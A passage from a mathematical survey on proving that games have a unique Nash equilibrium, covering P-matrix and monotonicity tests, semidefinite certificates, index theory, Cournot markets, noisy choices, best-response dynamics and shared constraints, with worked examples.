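The right side contains only squares and a square multiplied by x₁, and x₁ is non-negative on the strategy set. So F is strongly monotone with constant 1/2, and we showed this without examining individual profiles.

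Leon and colleagues search for such formulas by computer, using a hierarchy of semidefinite programs. The program at each level finds the largest number λ for which a formula of limited degree proves that the smallest eigenvalue of S is at least λ everywhere, and higher levels allow higher degrees. Under a mild condition on how the polynomials describe the strategy set, the values of λ rise towards the true minimum, so if that minimum is positive, some finite level proves it. Monotone games with a minimum of exactly zero may never be certified, but they have zero volume in the space of coefficients. The hierarchy therefore certifies almost all monotone games at some finite level, though that level isn't known in advance.

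One of their examples is the absent-minded driver, who passes two exits and cannot tell them apart. Leaving at the first exit gives a payoff of 0, leaving at the second gives 4, and driving past both gives 1. If the driver continues with probability x at each exit, the expected payoff is 4x − 3x². The program returns a λ of about 6 at level 2, which matches the second derivative of the negated payoff, and the unique best choice is x = 2/3. In a two-player zero-sum game without an equilibrium, level 2 gives a λ of about −10. This game is not monotone, because A is constant and −10 is the exact eigenvalue. In general, a negative λ does not prove that a game is not monotone, because a higher level might give a larger λ.

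### Reported running times

Leon and colleagues ran their programs on a laptop. A two-player game of degree 4 took 0.05 seconds, and one of degree 5 with a single variable per player took 0.009 seconds. A game of degree 8 with two variables per player took 37.5 seconds. For polynomials of degree 4 or 6, they quote a practical limit of "a handful or a dozen variables".

Eigenvalue tests on a constant matrix can be run on much larger games. Jin and colleagues timed them with and without grouping, on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

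| Players | All players separately | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.003 s | 0.003 s |
| 2,500 | 5.9 s | 0.7 s |
| 10,000 | 333 s | 7 s |
| 40,000 | out of memory | 117 s |

These times are for symmetric matrices. With 40,000 players, memory is the obstacle, because the matrix has 1.6 billion entries, which fill almost 13 gigabytes at the usual precision.

### Rounding near a zero minor

A computed minor close to zero may have the wrong sign. Let A have rows (1, 3) and (1/3, 1), with intercepts of 3 and 1. Its determinant is zero, and every non-negative pair with x₁ + 3x₂ = 3 is an equilibrium. If we enter 1/3 as 0.333, the determinant becomes 0.001, so A passes the test and (0, 1) is the only equilibrium. If we enter it as 0.334, the determinant becomes −0.002 and (3, 0) is also an equilibrium.

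The size of a determinant is a poor guide to how safe a pass is. If fifty players do not affect one another's choices and each has an own curvature of 0.1, the game is well behaved, yet the full determinant is 10⁻⁵⁰. Dividing each row by its diagonal entry removes this effect of scale. The smallest eigenvalue of S is easier to interpret. If no entry of A is off by more than ε, that eigenvalue is off by at most nε, so a pass is safe when the eigenvalue is larger than nε.

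Rounding during the calculation can produce wrong results even when the data are exact. In a 10-by-10 example of Rump's, the true largest real eigenvalue is 1, but standard software returned 1.0013. Between about 0.9998 and 1.0002, ordinary double precision was not accurate enough to determine the sign of the determinant. Rump warns that some of the results for the sign-pattern method may be numerical artefacts for this reason. When a result depends on a narrow margin, we can repeat the decisive calculation in exact fractions. For a proposed H or C, this requires checking only one or two matrices.

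### The cyclic game

For the three-player ring, the fast tests settle every value of c. The eigenvalue test passes for c between −1 and 2, and the test for complements shows that −1 is the exact lower limit. For c ≥ 2, the matrix B from the worked example proves that no weights exist, since each diagonal entry of BA is 1 − c/2. The search for C still succeeds for every positive c. At c = 3, for example, C = 10I − 2P + 7P² gives AC = 31I + 28P + P², and both matrices have dominant diagonals.

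If the players respond with different strengths c₁, c₂ and c₃, only the product c₁c₂c₃ matters. A is a P-matrix exactly when the product is above −1, and weights exist exactly when the product is above −1 and below 8. The upper limit is a case of the secant criterion from control theory, which *A passivity-based stability criterion for a class of interconnected systems* (2007) relates to the existence of weights. For example, strengths of 0.5, 2 and 7 have a product of 7, so suitable weights exist even though one response is very strong.

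A longer ring is no harder to check. Removing any player from a ring of 51 turns it into a chain in which each player responds only to earlier ones, so every smaller minor is 1. That leaves only one of the 2⁵¹ − 1 minors to check, the full determinant, which is 1 + c⁵¹.

When c is near −1, a small error in c can change whether an equilibrium exists. In the three-player ring with intercepts of 1 and c = −0.999, the determinant is about 0.003, and every player chooses 1,000 at the only equilibrium. At c = −1.001, there is no equilibrium.

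## What to do when a test fails

A failed test seldom proves that the game has several equilibria. In a linear-quadratic game with non-negative choices, failing the P-matrix test proves that some intercept vector gives two or more equilibria, but an analyst is usually interested in one particular vector. In a nonlinear game, the test may fail because of a profile that the players would never choose. Several methods can still determine whether the equilibrium is unique, but they require more work or more knowledge of the game.

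### Uniqueness for particular intercepts

The first section's game with weights of 2 has best replies max(0, a₁ − 2x₂) and max(0, a₂ − 2x₁). With intercepts (1, 1) it has three equilibria, but with intercepts (1, 3) it has only one, (0, 3). Player 1 cannot be the only active player, because player 1 would choose 1 and player 2 would then choose 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 0. Both cannot be active either, because the two equations would require x₂ = −1/3. The equilibrium is also unique whenever both intercepts are positive and one is more than twice the other.

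We can reach the same answer without listing cases by narrowing the range in which an equilibrium can lie. Player 1 never chooses more than 1, so player 2 always chooses at least 3 − 2 = 1. Player 1's best reply to 1 or more is 0, and player 2's best reply to 0 is 3. In any game of substitutes, the best replies to the highest possible choices are lower bounds on the players' choices, and the best replies to those lower bounds are new upper bounds. Every equilibrium lies between the bounds, so if the bounds meet, there is only one equilibrium.

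The bounds can also fail to meet. With intercepts (1, 1), they stay at 0 and 1 because (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both equilibria. But they also stay at 0 and 1 in the three-player ring with c = 3 and intercepts of 1, which has a single equilibrium. Even when the bounds don't meet for every player, they may show that some players sit at a limit in every equilibrium. We can drop those players, and the P-matrix test then only has to pass for the rest.

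In a game with complements and no upper limits, a failed P-matrix test means there is no equilibrium at all when the intercepts are positive. The P-matrix section showed that such a game has an equilibrium at intercepts of 1 only if A is a P-matrix, and the same argument works for any positive intercepts.

### Worst-case bounds and the race game

In the two-player race game from the network section, efforts lie between 1 and 5, and the best reply to an effort z is min(5, 1 + s·z(5 − z)). Parise and Ozdaglar's row-sum test establishes uniqueness only for s below 0.2, although the true threshold is 0.4866.

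A sharper matrix test on the same box would not help. The interaction matrix has 1 on its diagonal, and its determinant is one minus the product of the slopes of the two best replies, s(5 − 2x₁) and s(5 − 2x₂). At the profile (5, 5) both slopes are −5s, so the determinant is 1 − 25s², which is zero or negative when s is at least 0.2. But neither player would choose 5 at that profile, since the best reply to an effort of 5 is 1.

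To find the true threshold, we start with the equilibrium in which both players choose the same effort x. It satisfies x = 1 + s·x(5 − x), so

2sx = 5s − 1 + √((5s − 1)² + 4s),

and the slope of the best reply there is 5s − 2sx = 1 − √((5s − 1)² + 4s). The slope is always below 1, so the determinant is positive as long as the slope is above −1. It reaches −1 when the square root equals 2, which gives

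6.25s² − 1.5s − 0.75 = 0.

The positive root is s ≈ 0.4866.

A positive determinant at this equilibrium does not rule out others, so we still have to check for equilibria with unequal efforts. If neither player is at the cap, subtracting one best-reply equation from the other and dividing by x₁ − x₂ gives x₁ + x₂ = 5 + 1/s. Adding the equations then gives x₁x₂ = (4s + 1)/s². Two different real numbers have this sum and product exactly when 25s² − 6s − 3 > 0, which is the same quadratic multiplied by 4. A player can be at the cap of 5 only if s is at least 1, because the rival's best reply to 5 is 1, and the best reply to 1 reaches 5 only if 1 + 4s ≥ 5. So the game has one equilibrium up to the threshold and more than one beyond it.

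This calculation used the formula for the best replies. Shrinking the box before testing takes less algebra. No best reply exceeds 1 + 6.25s, and on the box from 1 to that number the P-matrix test passes for all s below 1/3. Best replies to efforts in this smaller box are at least 1 + 4s, and with that as the new lower limit, the test passes for all s below about 0.427. Further rounds of shrinking bring this bound on s as close to 0.4866 as one likes.

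### Counting equilibria by sign

The determinant at the symmetric equilibrium changed sign exactly where new equilibria appeared. Index theory explains why, because it assigns each equilibrium a sign, called its index, and the indices must add up to 1.

The one-player case shows why. Suppose the player chooses a number from an interval, at a cost that need not be convex, and plot the marginal cost F. Extend the curve past each end of the interval with an upward-sloping line. The extended curve is negative far to the left and positive far to the right, and it crosses zero once for each solution of the variational inequality. A solution at an end of the interval corresponds to a crossing on one of the added lines. Each upward crossing counts as +1 and each downward crossing as −1. The total is 1 because the curve starts below zero and ends above it.

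With n players on a bounded box, the determinant of A for the players strictly between their limits replaces the direction of the crossing. A profile at which everyone is at a limit counts as +1. Simsek, Ozdaglar and Acemoglu (2007), in *Generalized Poincaré-Hopf Theorem for Compact Nonsmooth Regions*, prove that the number of solutions is finite and their indices add up to 1, provided that two things hold at every solution:

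- The determinant is not zero.
- Every player at a limit has a non-zero marginal cost, so that a small change in the game would not move them off it. This condition is called strict complementarity.

Their proof extends F beyond the strategy set the same way the added lines do, then applies the Poincaré–Hopf theorem, a classical result on the zeros of vector fields.

In the race game with s = 0.6, for instance, the equilibria are as follows.

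| Efforts | Determinant | Index |
|---|---|---|
| (3.77, 3.77) | −1.34 | −1 |
| (4.62, 2.04) | 2.40 | +1 |
| (2.04, 4.62) | 2.40 | +1 |

If the index is +1 at every equilibrium, there is exactly one equilibrium. Index counting requires one minor to be positive at each equilibrium, whereas the P-matrix test requires every principal minor to be positive at every profile.

The theorem also gives a quick way to prove that a game has several equilibria, which is to find one equilibrium by any method and compute its determinant. If the determinant is negative, there must be other equilibria, and at least two others when the theorem's conditions hold. A positive determinant at one equilibrium doesn't prove that it is the only one.

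Without strict complementarity, the count can be wrong. In the game with weights of 2, intercepts of (1, 2) give two equilibria, (0, 2) and (1, 0). Strict complementarity fails at (1, 0) because player 2 chooses zero and has a marginal cost of exactly zero. Both equilibria would get an index of +1, for a total of 2.

*On the Uniqueness of Solutions for Nonlinear and Mixed Complementarity Problems* (Simsek, Ozdaglar and Acemoglu, 2005) drops strict complementarity. Instead, it requires certain minors to be positive at each equilibrium. There is one minor for each set made up of all the players strictly between their limits and any or none of the other players whose marginal cost is zero. At (1, 0) these sets are {1} and {1, 2}, with minors 1 and −3, so the condition correctly fails. With weights of 1/2 and intercepts of (1, 1/2), the profile (1, 0) is again an equilibrium with an indifferent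 player 2, but the minors are now 1 and 3/4, and the equilibrium is unique.

The 2007 theorem also covers bounded convex sets that are not boxes, if smooth inequalities describe them and the gradients of the binding constraints are linearly independent. The determinant then involves only directions along the binding constraints and includes a term for their curvature. Index counting therefore also works for players with joint limits on several quantities, where the ordinary P-matrix test can mislead.

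### Checking equilibria that nobody has found

Index counting is hard to apply because its condition must hold at every equilibrium, including those the analyst has not found. A complete list of equilibria would already show whether there is only one, making the theorem unnecessary. Without such a list, the analyst can use the equilibrium conditions to determine the sign of the determinant.

In one of the examples of Simsek and colleagues, n players choose numbers between positive limits and share the cost

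−Σ dᵢ ln(xᵢ/Rᵢ),

where the dᵢ are positive constants and Rᵢ is 1 plus the sum of everyone else's choices. The marginal cost of player i is −dᵢ/xᵢ + Σ dⱼ/Rⱼ, with the sum running over the other players. This cost is not convex, and the diagonal of A can be negative at some profiles, so the P-matrix test fails in general.

At any solution, each player i whose marginal cost is zero satisfies dᵢ/xᵢ = Σ dⱼ/Rⱼ. Multiplying each entry of row i of A by the matching choice xₖ and substituting for dᵢ/xᵢ gives a row sum of Σ dⱼ/Rⱼ², which is positive. Since the off-diagonal entries are never positive, the rescaled diagonal entry exceeds the combined size of the others. All the minors that the theorem requires are therefore positive, and there is exactly one solution. It is also the only Nash equilibrium, because the profile that minimises the shared cost is an equilibrium and every equilibrium is a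 solution.

### Cournot markets

Economists had used index counting for Cournot competition before these general results. Kolstad and Mathiesen proved a uniqueness theorem in 1987, building on work by Saigal and Simon. As Simsek and colleagues state it, the theorem makes three assumptions about F:

- Some bounded region contains a point y for every profile x outside it, such that F(x)·(y − x) < 0. No equilibrium can then lie outside the region.
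- At every equilibrium, each firm that produces nothing would strictly lose by starting.
- At every equilibrium, the determinant of A for the firms that do produce is positive.

To see what the condition on the determinant means, let p(Q) be the price at total output Q and cᵢ(xᵢ) firm i's cost of production. The firm's marginal cost in the sense of F is cᵢ′ − p − xᵢp′. Every entry in row i of A is −(p′ + xᵢp″), and the diagonal entry has an extra cᵢ″ − p′. Provided these extra terms are positive, the determinant is positive exactly when

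Σ (p′ + xᵢp″)/(cᵢ″ − p′) < 1,

where the sum runs over the active firms. The numerator is the change in firm i's marginal revenue when a rival produces one more unit. If that is never positive, as in linear Cournot competition, the condition holds automatically.

Some markets satisfy the condition even though more output by rivals can raise a firm's marginal revenue. Let the price be Q^(−e) for some e > 0, and let each firm have a constant positive unit cost. With m active firms, the sum is e + 1 − m, so the condition holds exactly when m exceeds e. Adding the active firms' first-order conditions shows that their unit costs sum to (m − e) times the price. Since unit costs are positive, m exceeds e at every equilibrium, so we can verify the condition without finding an equilibrium.

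Gaudet and Salant objected in 1991 that the assumption about idle firms may be too restrictive and often fails in practical examples. The assumption is also hard to verify without finding every equilibrium. The 2005 theorem addresses this objection by including extra minors.

Another approach to Cournot markets uses the industry's total revenue, p(Q)Q. Murphy, Sherali and Soyster proved in 1982 that there is at most one equilibrium if total revenue is concave in output, the price falls as output rises, and costs are convex, provided that either revenue is strictly concave or every firm's costs are strictly convex. Von Mouche and Quartieri give a short proof in *Cournot Equilibrium Uniqueness in Case of Concave Industry Revenue* (2015).

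Suppose there are two equilibria, with total output in the second at least as high as in the first. Let J be the firms that produce more in the second. No firm in J gains by producing more in the first equilibrium or less in the second, so each firm's marginal revenue minus marginal production cost is at most zero in the first and at least zero in the second. But the sum of these firms' marginal revenues cannot be higher in the second. If we treat them as one firm facing a fixed output from the rest, its revenue is concave, so its marginal revenue falls as it expands, and the lower price reduces it further. The firms' marginal production costs do not fall. With strict curvature in revenue or costs, this contradicts the inequalities above.

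This proof adds up the conditions only for the players who expand, a group that depends on the two equilibria, while Rosen's argument sums over all players.

Von Mouche and Quartieri correct an earlier claim that a convex price function could replace strict curvature. In their counterexample, one firm's unit cost is far too high for it to produce, and the other's is 1/4. For total output Q between 2 and 3, the price is 9/(4Q) + 1/4, so the second firm's profit is 9/4 at every output in that range, and all these outputs are equilibria.

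Their extension allows capacity limits and costs with kinks. Instead of strict curvature, it requires that total revenue never rise with output and that production costs strictly increase. The extension covers the game from the section on strong monotonicity in which two bidders share a resource in proportion to their bids. That game is a Cournot market with price 1/Q and a unit cost of 1, so total revenue is always 1. The theorem therefore proves uniqueness in a game where no choice of player weights passes the monotonicity test.

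### Matching pennies and noisy choices

In a finite game, each player chooses a probability for each of their actions. Expected cost is linear in a player's own probabilities, so changing them does not affect that player's own marginal costs, and the diagonal of A is zero. Both the P-matrix test and the positive definiteness test require a positive diagonal, whatever the player weights, so no finite game can pass either one.

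Yet a finite game can have a single equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. If x₁ and x₂ are the probabilities of heads, then

F(x) = (2 − 4x₂, 4x₁ − 2),

and A has rows (0, −4) and (4, 0). Its symmetric part is zero, so F is monotone. The only solution of F(x) = 0 is (1/2, 1/2), and since it lies strictly between the limits, the argument for the ring at c = 2 shows that it is the only equilibrium. Index counting agrees, since the determinant is 16.

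A common way to make such games pass the strict tests is to assume that players make noisy choices. Add to each player's cost the term

τ(xᵢ ln xᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) ln(1 − xᵢ)),

which is minus τ times the entropy of the player's choice, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The number τ > 0 sets the amount of noise. The best reply is then to choose heads with log-odds equal to its expected advantage over tails, divided by τ. A profile in which everyone does so is a logit quantal response equilibrium, a concept that McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995.

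The second derivative of the new term is at least 4τ, so in matching pennies the smallest eigenvalue of S is also at least 4τ. The noisy game is therefore strongly monotone for every τ > 0.

In other finite games, the test passes only if the noise τ is large enough relative to the interaction between the players. Suppose instead that both players win 1 if the coins match and lose 1 otherwise. Both off-diagonal entries of A are now −4, so the smallest eigenvalue of S is at least 4τ − 4, and the test passes for τ above 1. This threshold cannot be lowered, because the game has more than one equilibrium whenever τ is below 1. If both players choose heads with probability x, and m = 2x − 1, the equilibrium condition is m = tanh(m/τ). For τ ≥ 1 the only solution is m = 0, while for τ < 1 there are two more. At τ = 1/2, both players choose heads with probability about 0.98 in one of these extra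 equilibria and about 0.02 in the other.

When each action's probability is a separate coordinate, the entropy term raises the smallest eigenvalue of S by at least τ, however many actions there are. If that eigenvalue never falls below −L in the original game, any τ above L makes it positive everywhere. In two-player zero-sum games, S is zero without the entropy term, so any positive τ works.

The result applies only to the noisy game. For example, if every payoff is zero, every profile of the original game is a Nash equilibrium, but with any amount of noise the only equilibrium is the one in which each player chooses all their actions with equal probability.

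### Using the shape of best replies

The theorem of Belhaj and colleagues on increasing best replies, which the network section mentioned, has a short proof when best replies are concave and each player chooses a positive amount even if the others choose zero. Suppose x and y are different equilibria, named so that some player chooses less in x than in y. Let t be the smallest of the ratios xᵢ/yᵢ, which lies strictly between 0 and 1. Every choice in x is at least t times the choice in y. Writing bᵢ for player i's best reply, we get

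xᵢ = bᵢ(x) ≥ bᵢ(ty) ≥ t·bᵢ(y) + (1 − t)·bᵢ(0) > t·yᵢ,

where the first inequality holds because best replies increase and the second because they are concave. This is true of every player, including the one whose ratio is exactly t, which is a contradiction. In the race game, best replies are concave but decrease once the rival's effort passes 2.5, so the argument does not apply.

When best replies are decreasing, it can help to rewrite the equilibrium conditions. On a box, these conditions depend only on the sign of each marginal cost Fᵢ, so we can replace Fᵢ with any continuous function that is positive, negative and zero at the same profiles without changing the solutions. Rosen's player weights are a special case, in which each Fᵢ is multiplied by a positive constant. Zenou and Zhou (2022), in *Network Games Made Simple*, call this replacement a sign-equivalent transformation and prove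 that boxes are the only strategy sets on which it always preserves the solutions.

The aim is to find a replacement that is the gradient of a single function, even when F is not. Take a symmetric network G on which player i's best reply to the neighbours' total zᵢ is a strictly decreasing function gᵢ(zᵢ). The usual marginal cost xᵢ − gᵢ(zᵢ) is positive exactly when zᵢ exceeds the total that would make xᵢ the best reply. So, where the inverse of gᵢ exists, we can use

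zᵢ − gᵢ⁻¹(xᵢ)

instead. The new interaction matrix is G with 1/|gᵢ′| on the diagonal. It is symmetric, so the new map is the gradient of a function, and that function is strictly convex if every |gᵢ′| is below 1/|λmin(G)|. The equilibrium is then the point where it is smallest. This is the lowest-eigenvalue test from the network section, but the transformation also gives a function to minimise, although the players respond with different strengths that vary with the profile.

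Zenou and Zhou use such transformations for several nonlinear models. In one, players provide a public good at a convex cost. They find a single equilibrium on the complete network, whereas the original model with linear costs has a continuum of equilibria.

### Conditions that give only existence

If no uniqueness argument works and the strategy sets are unbounded, the game may not have an equilibrium at all. Arefizadeh and Nedić prove existence under conditions that some games satisfy without passing the P-matrix test. They use the normal map

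N(v) = v − Π(v) + F(Π(v)),

where v can be any point and Π(v) is the nearest point of the strategy set. A profile x solves the variational inequality exactly when x = Π(v) for some v with N(v) = 0.

The theorem assumes that ‖N(v)‖ grows without limit as ‖v‖ does, so ‖N(v)‖² has a minimum. At that minimum, the first-order condition requires MᵀN(v) = 0 for some matrix M in the generalised Jacobian of N, which extends the derivative to points where N has a kink. The theorem also assumes that no such M satisfies this equation where N(v) is non-zero. N(v) must therefore be zero at the minimum, so a solution exists.

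This argument does not limit the number of solutions. Suppose two players with non-negative choices both have the marginal cost x₁ + x₂ − 1. The game satisfies the theorem's assumptions, but every non-negative pair with x₁ + x₂ = 1 is an equilibrium. Arefizadeh and Nedić's example with rows (1, 2) and (3, 1) has only one equilibrium when the intercepts are zero, but proving this takes a separate argument. With intercepts of 1, the same matrix gives three equilibria: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/5, 2/5).

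### The cyclic game

For the three-player ring, the P-matrix test fails when c ≤ −1. If c is below −1 and choices have no upper limits, the game almost never has a unique equilibrium. Given a choice by player 3, working out the best replies once round the ring produces a new choice for player 3. The new choice is a convex, non-decreasing function of the old one, with a slope of |c|³ for large choices, and an equilibrium is a point where the two are equal. Because the slope eventually exceeds 1, the curve meets the 45-degree line twice or not at all, except for borderline intercepts, where it meets the line once. With c = −2, for example, intercepts of 1 give no equilibrium, and intercepts of −1 give the two already found, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1).

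Capping each choice at M > 1 changes both results. With intercepts of 1, best replies are min(M, 1 + 2xᵢ₋₁), which are increasing, concave and positive at zero, so there is exactly one equilibrium, (M, M, M). With intercepts of −1, (M, M, M) becomes a third equilibrium. The determinant at (1, 1, 1) is 1 − 8 = −7, so that equilibrium has index −1, and the other two have index +1. Without the cap the indices add up to 0, so the index theorem needs a bounded strategy set.

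## What a passed test does not establish

A passed test shows that a game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. It does not show that players who start elsewhere will reach that equilibrium, or that the equilibrium will stay nearly the same when the costs change a little. The tests also assume that no player's choice limits what the others may choose, which is not true in some applications.

### Best replies in the ring

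Parise and Ozdaglar compare three versions of best-response dynamics:

- **Simultaneous:** in each round, all players switch to their best replies to the previous round's choices.
- **Sequential:** the players take turns, and each replies to the current choices.
- **Continuous:** all players move steadily towards their current best replies, so that dx/dt = B(x) − x, where B(x) is the profile of best replies to x.

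In the cyclic game with intercepts of 1 and positive c, the only equilibrium is for every player to choose 1/(1 + c). Near this equilibrium all choices are positive, so the best replies are linear and eigenvalues determine how e, the vector of the players' deviations from equilibrium, changes.

A simultaneous round turns e into −cPe. P only shifts the deviations around the ring, so each round multiplies the length of e by c, and the process converges if and only if c is below 1.

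In a sequential round where the players move in the order 1, 2, 3, their deviations become −ce₃, c²e₃ and −c³e₃, so each round multiplies player 3's deviation by −c³. If they move in the opposite order, the non-zero eigenvalues of a round have size c^(3/2). The threshold for c is again 1 in both cases.

In the continuous process, de/dt = −Ae, so the deviations die out exactly when every eigenvalue of A has a positive real part. These eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c/2 ± (√3/2)ci (see the section on strong monotonicity), so the threshold is c = 2.

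| Strength c | Simultaneous | Sequential | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| between 0 and 1 | converges | converges | converges |
| between 1 and 2 | keeps cycling | keeps cycling | converges |
| above 2 | keeps cycling | keeps cycling | keeps cycling |

Once c exceeds 1, each player overreacts to the one before, and the deviations grow until someone's best reply is 0. The next player's best reply is then 1, and the one after that is 0 again. If players reply in turn, they therefore end up in a cycle of six profiles: (1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). If all players start at 0 and reply simultaneously, they all alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

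At c = 3, the continuous process circles the equilibrium about once every 2.4 units of time, and each turn multiplies a small deviation by about 3.4. The spiral stays bounded because every best reply lies between 0 and 1, but the players never settle unless all three start with the same choice. In that case they stay equal and converge.

Game theorists have known of finite games with this behaviour for decades. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) discusses two, Shapley's, with two players and three actions each, and Jordan's, with three players and two actions each. Both have a single Nash equilibrium, but in fictitious play, where players reply to the average of the others' past actions, play approaches a six-sided cycle. With suitable labels for the actions, each of Jordan's players wants to differ from the player before, so the game is a finite version of the ring.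 The paper proves that such cycles are stable under best-response dynamics if no player can gain by a switch that leaves the cycle. It also shows that payoffs on Jordan's cycle can be much higher than at the equilibrium.

### Which tests guarantee convergence

If the matrix Υ is a P-matrix, all three processes converge from every starting point. The joint best reply then shrinks scaled distances to at most r times their old value, for some r below 1. In the sequential process, the largest scaled deviation falls to at most r times its old value once every player has moved. In the continuous process, it shrinks at a rate of at least 1 − r. The discrete results come from Scutari and colleagues, who also allow random updates with delays. Parise and Ozdaglar add the continuous result. In the race game, the P-matrix condition guarantees convergence for s below 0.2.

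Strong monotonicity guarantees convergence of the continuous process, provided each player's cost is quadratic in their own choice. Parise and Ozdaglar prove this with the function

Ũ(x) = F(x)·(x − B(x)) − ½‖x − B(x)‖²,

written here for own curvatures of 1. Ũ is the total amount that the players could save if each switched to a best reply while the others stayed put. It is never negative, and it is zero only at the equilibrium. Where no limit binds, B(x) − x = −F(x), so Ũ = ½‖F(x)‖² and its rate of change is −F(x)·AF(x), which is at most −μ‖F(x)‖². The total therefore keeps falling until no savings remain.

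This argument covers gradual movement but not jumps to a best reply. Linear Cournot competition among four firms is a strongly monotone game in which each firm's best reply falls by 0.5 units for every unit the other three add. If all four start above the equilibrium by the same small amount and reply simultaneously, each cuts output by 2.5 times that amount and ends up 1.5 times as far below the equilibrium as it was above. Sequential replies do converge in this game, because it has a strongly convex potential and each move lowers it.

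Without a potential, sequential replies can also fail to converge. Parise and Ozdaglar change the first player's strength from 0.5 to −1.5, so this player follows the others while they still react against everyone. The game remains strongly monotone, with a constant of 0.5. But when the players take turns in order, each round eventually multiplies a small deviation by about −1.38.

The P-matrix property alone does not guarantee that any of the three processes converges, as the ring with c = 3 shows. Parise and Ozdaglar prove a local result for games of substitutes on symmetric networks, where each player picks one number and own costs are quadratic. After scaling, A = I + KG, where K is a diagonal matrix of positive strengths. KG has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix K^(1/2)GK^(1/2), so the eigenvalues of A are all real. Any real eigenvalue of a P-matrix is positive, so the equilibrium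 is locally stable under the continuous process. The result also requires strict complementarity, so that players at a bound stay there after a small disturbance. The argument does not apply to the one-way ring, whose eigenvalues are not all real.

Stability also depends on how quickly each player adjusts, which has no effect on the number of equilibria. In a ring with positive strengths c₁, c₂ and c₃, the secant criterion guarantees that the equilibrium is stable under the continuous process, whatever the players' speeds, if the product of the strengths is below 8. *A passivity-based stability criterion for a class of interconnected systems* notes that the criterion is also necessary when all speeds are equal. With unequal speeds, the equilibrium can be stable above that limit. For example, if all three strengths are 3, their product is 27, but the equilibrium is locally stable when one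 player adjusts twelve times more slowly than the other two.

Players who start far from a locally stable equilibrium may not converge to it. *A passivity-based approach to stability of spatially distributed systems* gives an example of a nonlinear ring that has both a stable equilibrium and a permanent cycle. Such a ring can pass the P-matrix test at every profile, because a ring of three passes whenever its slopes are non-negative.

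### Why small steps converge when full replies do not

When own curvatures are 1, the joint best reply is Π(x − F(x)), where Π again sends a point to the nearest point of X. It is a gradient step of size 1. Now let the players take steps of size τ instead, from x to Π(x − τF(x)). Π never increases distances, so if F is strongly monotone with constant μ and never stretches a distance by more than a factor β, the squared distance between two profiles after one step is at most

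‖x − y‖² − 2τ(F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) + τ²‖F(x) − F(y)‖² ≤ (1 − 2τμ + τ²β²)‖x − y‖².

The middle term on the left, proportional to τ, measures how far the step moves the profiles towards each other. The last term, proportional to τ², measures the overshoot. Small enough steps therefore bring the profiles closer together, but a step of size 1 may overshoot by more than it gains. Sharma states the resulting limit, τ < 2μ/β², for distances that weight the players differently.

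In the ring with c = 1.5, μ is 0.25 and β is 2.5, so the limit guarantees convergence for steps below 0.08. The exact limit comes from the eigenvalues of I − τA and is

(2 − c)/(1 − c + c²),

or 2/7 at c = 1.5. The best step size is 1/7, and even then a round may bring the players only 1.8% closer to the equilibrium. At c = 1 the exact limit is 1, where full best replies stop converging. At c = 2 it is zero, because F is then monotone but not strongly monotone, and every step size makes the players spiral outwards.

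For monotone games, *Distributed control and game design* (2019) describes the extragradient method. In each round, players take a trial step, compute their marginal costs there, and then use those marginal costs to step from their original position. On bounded strategy sets, the method converges for any τ below 1/β, which is 1/3 for the ring at c = 2. An analyst can use it to compute an equilibrium, but real players would have to coordinate on the trial steps.

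### Uniqueness under a shared constraint

Firms may share a cap on total emissions, or users may share a link with limited capacity. A profile is then a generalised Nash equilibrium if it meets the shared constraint and no player can lower their cost by changing only their own choice without violating that constraint.

The P-matrix test gives no guarantee for such a constraint, even for the variational inequality. Let A = I + 3P with zero intercepts, allow negative choices, and restrict the players to the segment t(1, −1, 0) with t between −1 and 1. Player 2 must then choose the opposite of player 1's number, and player 3 must choose 0. At the point t, F equals t(1, 2, −3), so the variational inequality becomes

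−t(s − t) ≥ 0 for every s between −1 and 1.

The inequality holds at t = 0, t = 1 and t = −1, where the left side is 0, 1 − s and 1 + s respectively. For any other t, it fails when s is at one end of the segment. The problem therefore has three solutions even though A is a P-matrix. On the box where each choice lies between −1 and 1, the only solution is the zero profile. The proof for boxes changes one player's choice at a time, which is impossible on the segment.

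The game has many more generalised Nash equilibria than these three. No player can move alone without leaving the segment, so every point on it is an equilibrium. When 0 < c < 2, F is strongly monotone and the variational inequality has only the solution t = 0, but every point on the segment is still an equilibrium.

The same gap appears when players have some freedom to move. In an example from *Distributed control and game design*, two players choose numbers between 0 and 1, and F(x) = (x₁ − x₂, x₁ + 2x₂). F is strongly monotone, and the only equilibrium is (0, 0). If the players must also satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, every point (s, 1 − s) with s from 1/2 to 1 is an equilibrium, but the variational inequality has only the solution (1, 0). At each of these equilibria, neither player wants to choose a larger number, and neither can choose a smaller one alone without violating the constraint. If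 s is below 1/2, the point is not an equilibrium because player 1 would rather choose a larger number and can do so.

The variational inequality has fewer solutions than the game has generalised Nash equilibria, because a solution x must satisfy F(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 for every permitted y, including those that several players can reach only by moving together. Every solution is a generalised Nash equilibrium, but an equilibrium can fail the inequality when moving from x to y requires two players to change their strategies.

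Rosen's concept of a normalised equilibrium explains which equilibria the inequality selects. Each player at a shared limit has a shadow price for it, the rate at which their cost would fall if the limit were relaxed. At the point (s, 1 − s) these prices are 2s − 1 for player 1 and 2 − s for player 2. A normalised equilibrium solves the variational inequality after each player's marginal cost has been multiplied by a positive weight, which makes the weighted shadow prices equal. With a weight of 1 for player 1 and ρ for player 2, the solution in the example is

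s = (1 + 2ρ)/(2 + ρ) for ρ up to 1,

and s = 1 for larger ρ. At ρ = 0.4, for instance, s is 3/4 and the shadow prices are 0.5 and 1.25. The profile (1/2, 1/2) is an equilibrium but not a normalised one, because player 1's shadow price there is zero and player 2's is not.

Under a shared constraint, player weights thus determine the equilibrium, whereas with separate strategy sets they help to prove uniqueness without changing the equilibrium. Rosen's uniqueness theorem applies to one set of weights at a time. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) states that the normalised equilibrium for given weights is unique if the weighted gradient map is strictly monotone. *On local uniqueness of normalized Nash equilibria* (2022) shows that, without convex costs, a non-degeneracy condition ensures that no other normalised equilibria for the same weights lie arbitrarily close by, though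 some may exist further away.

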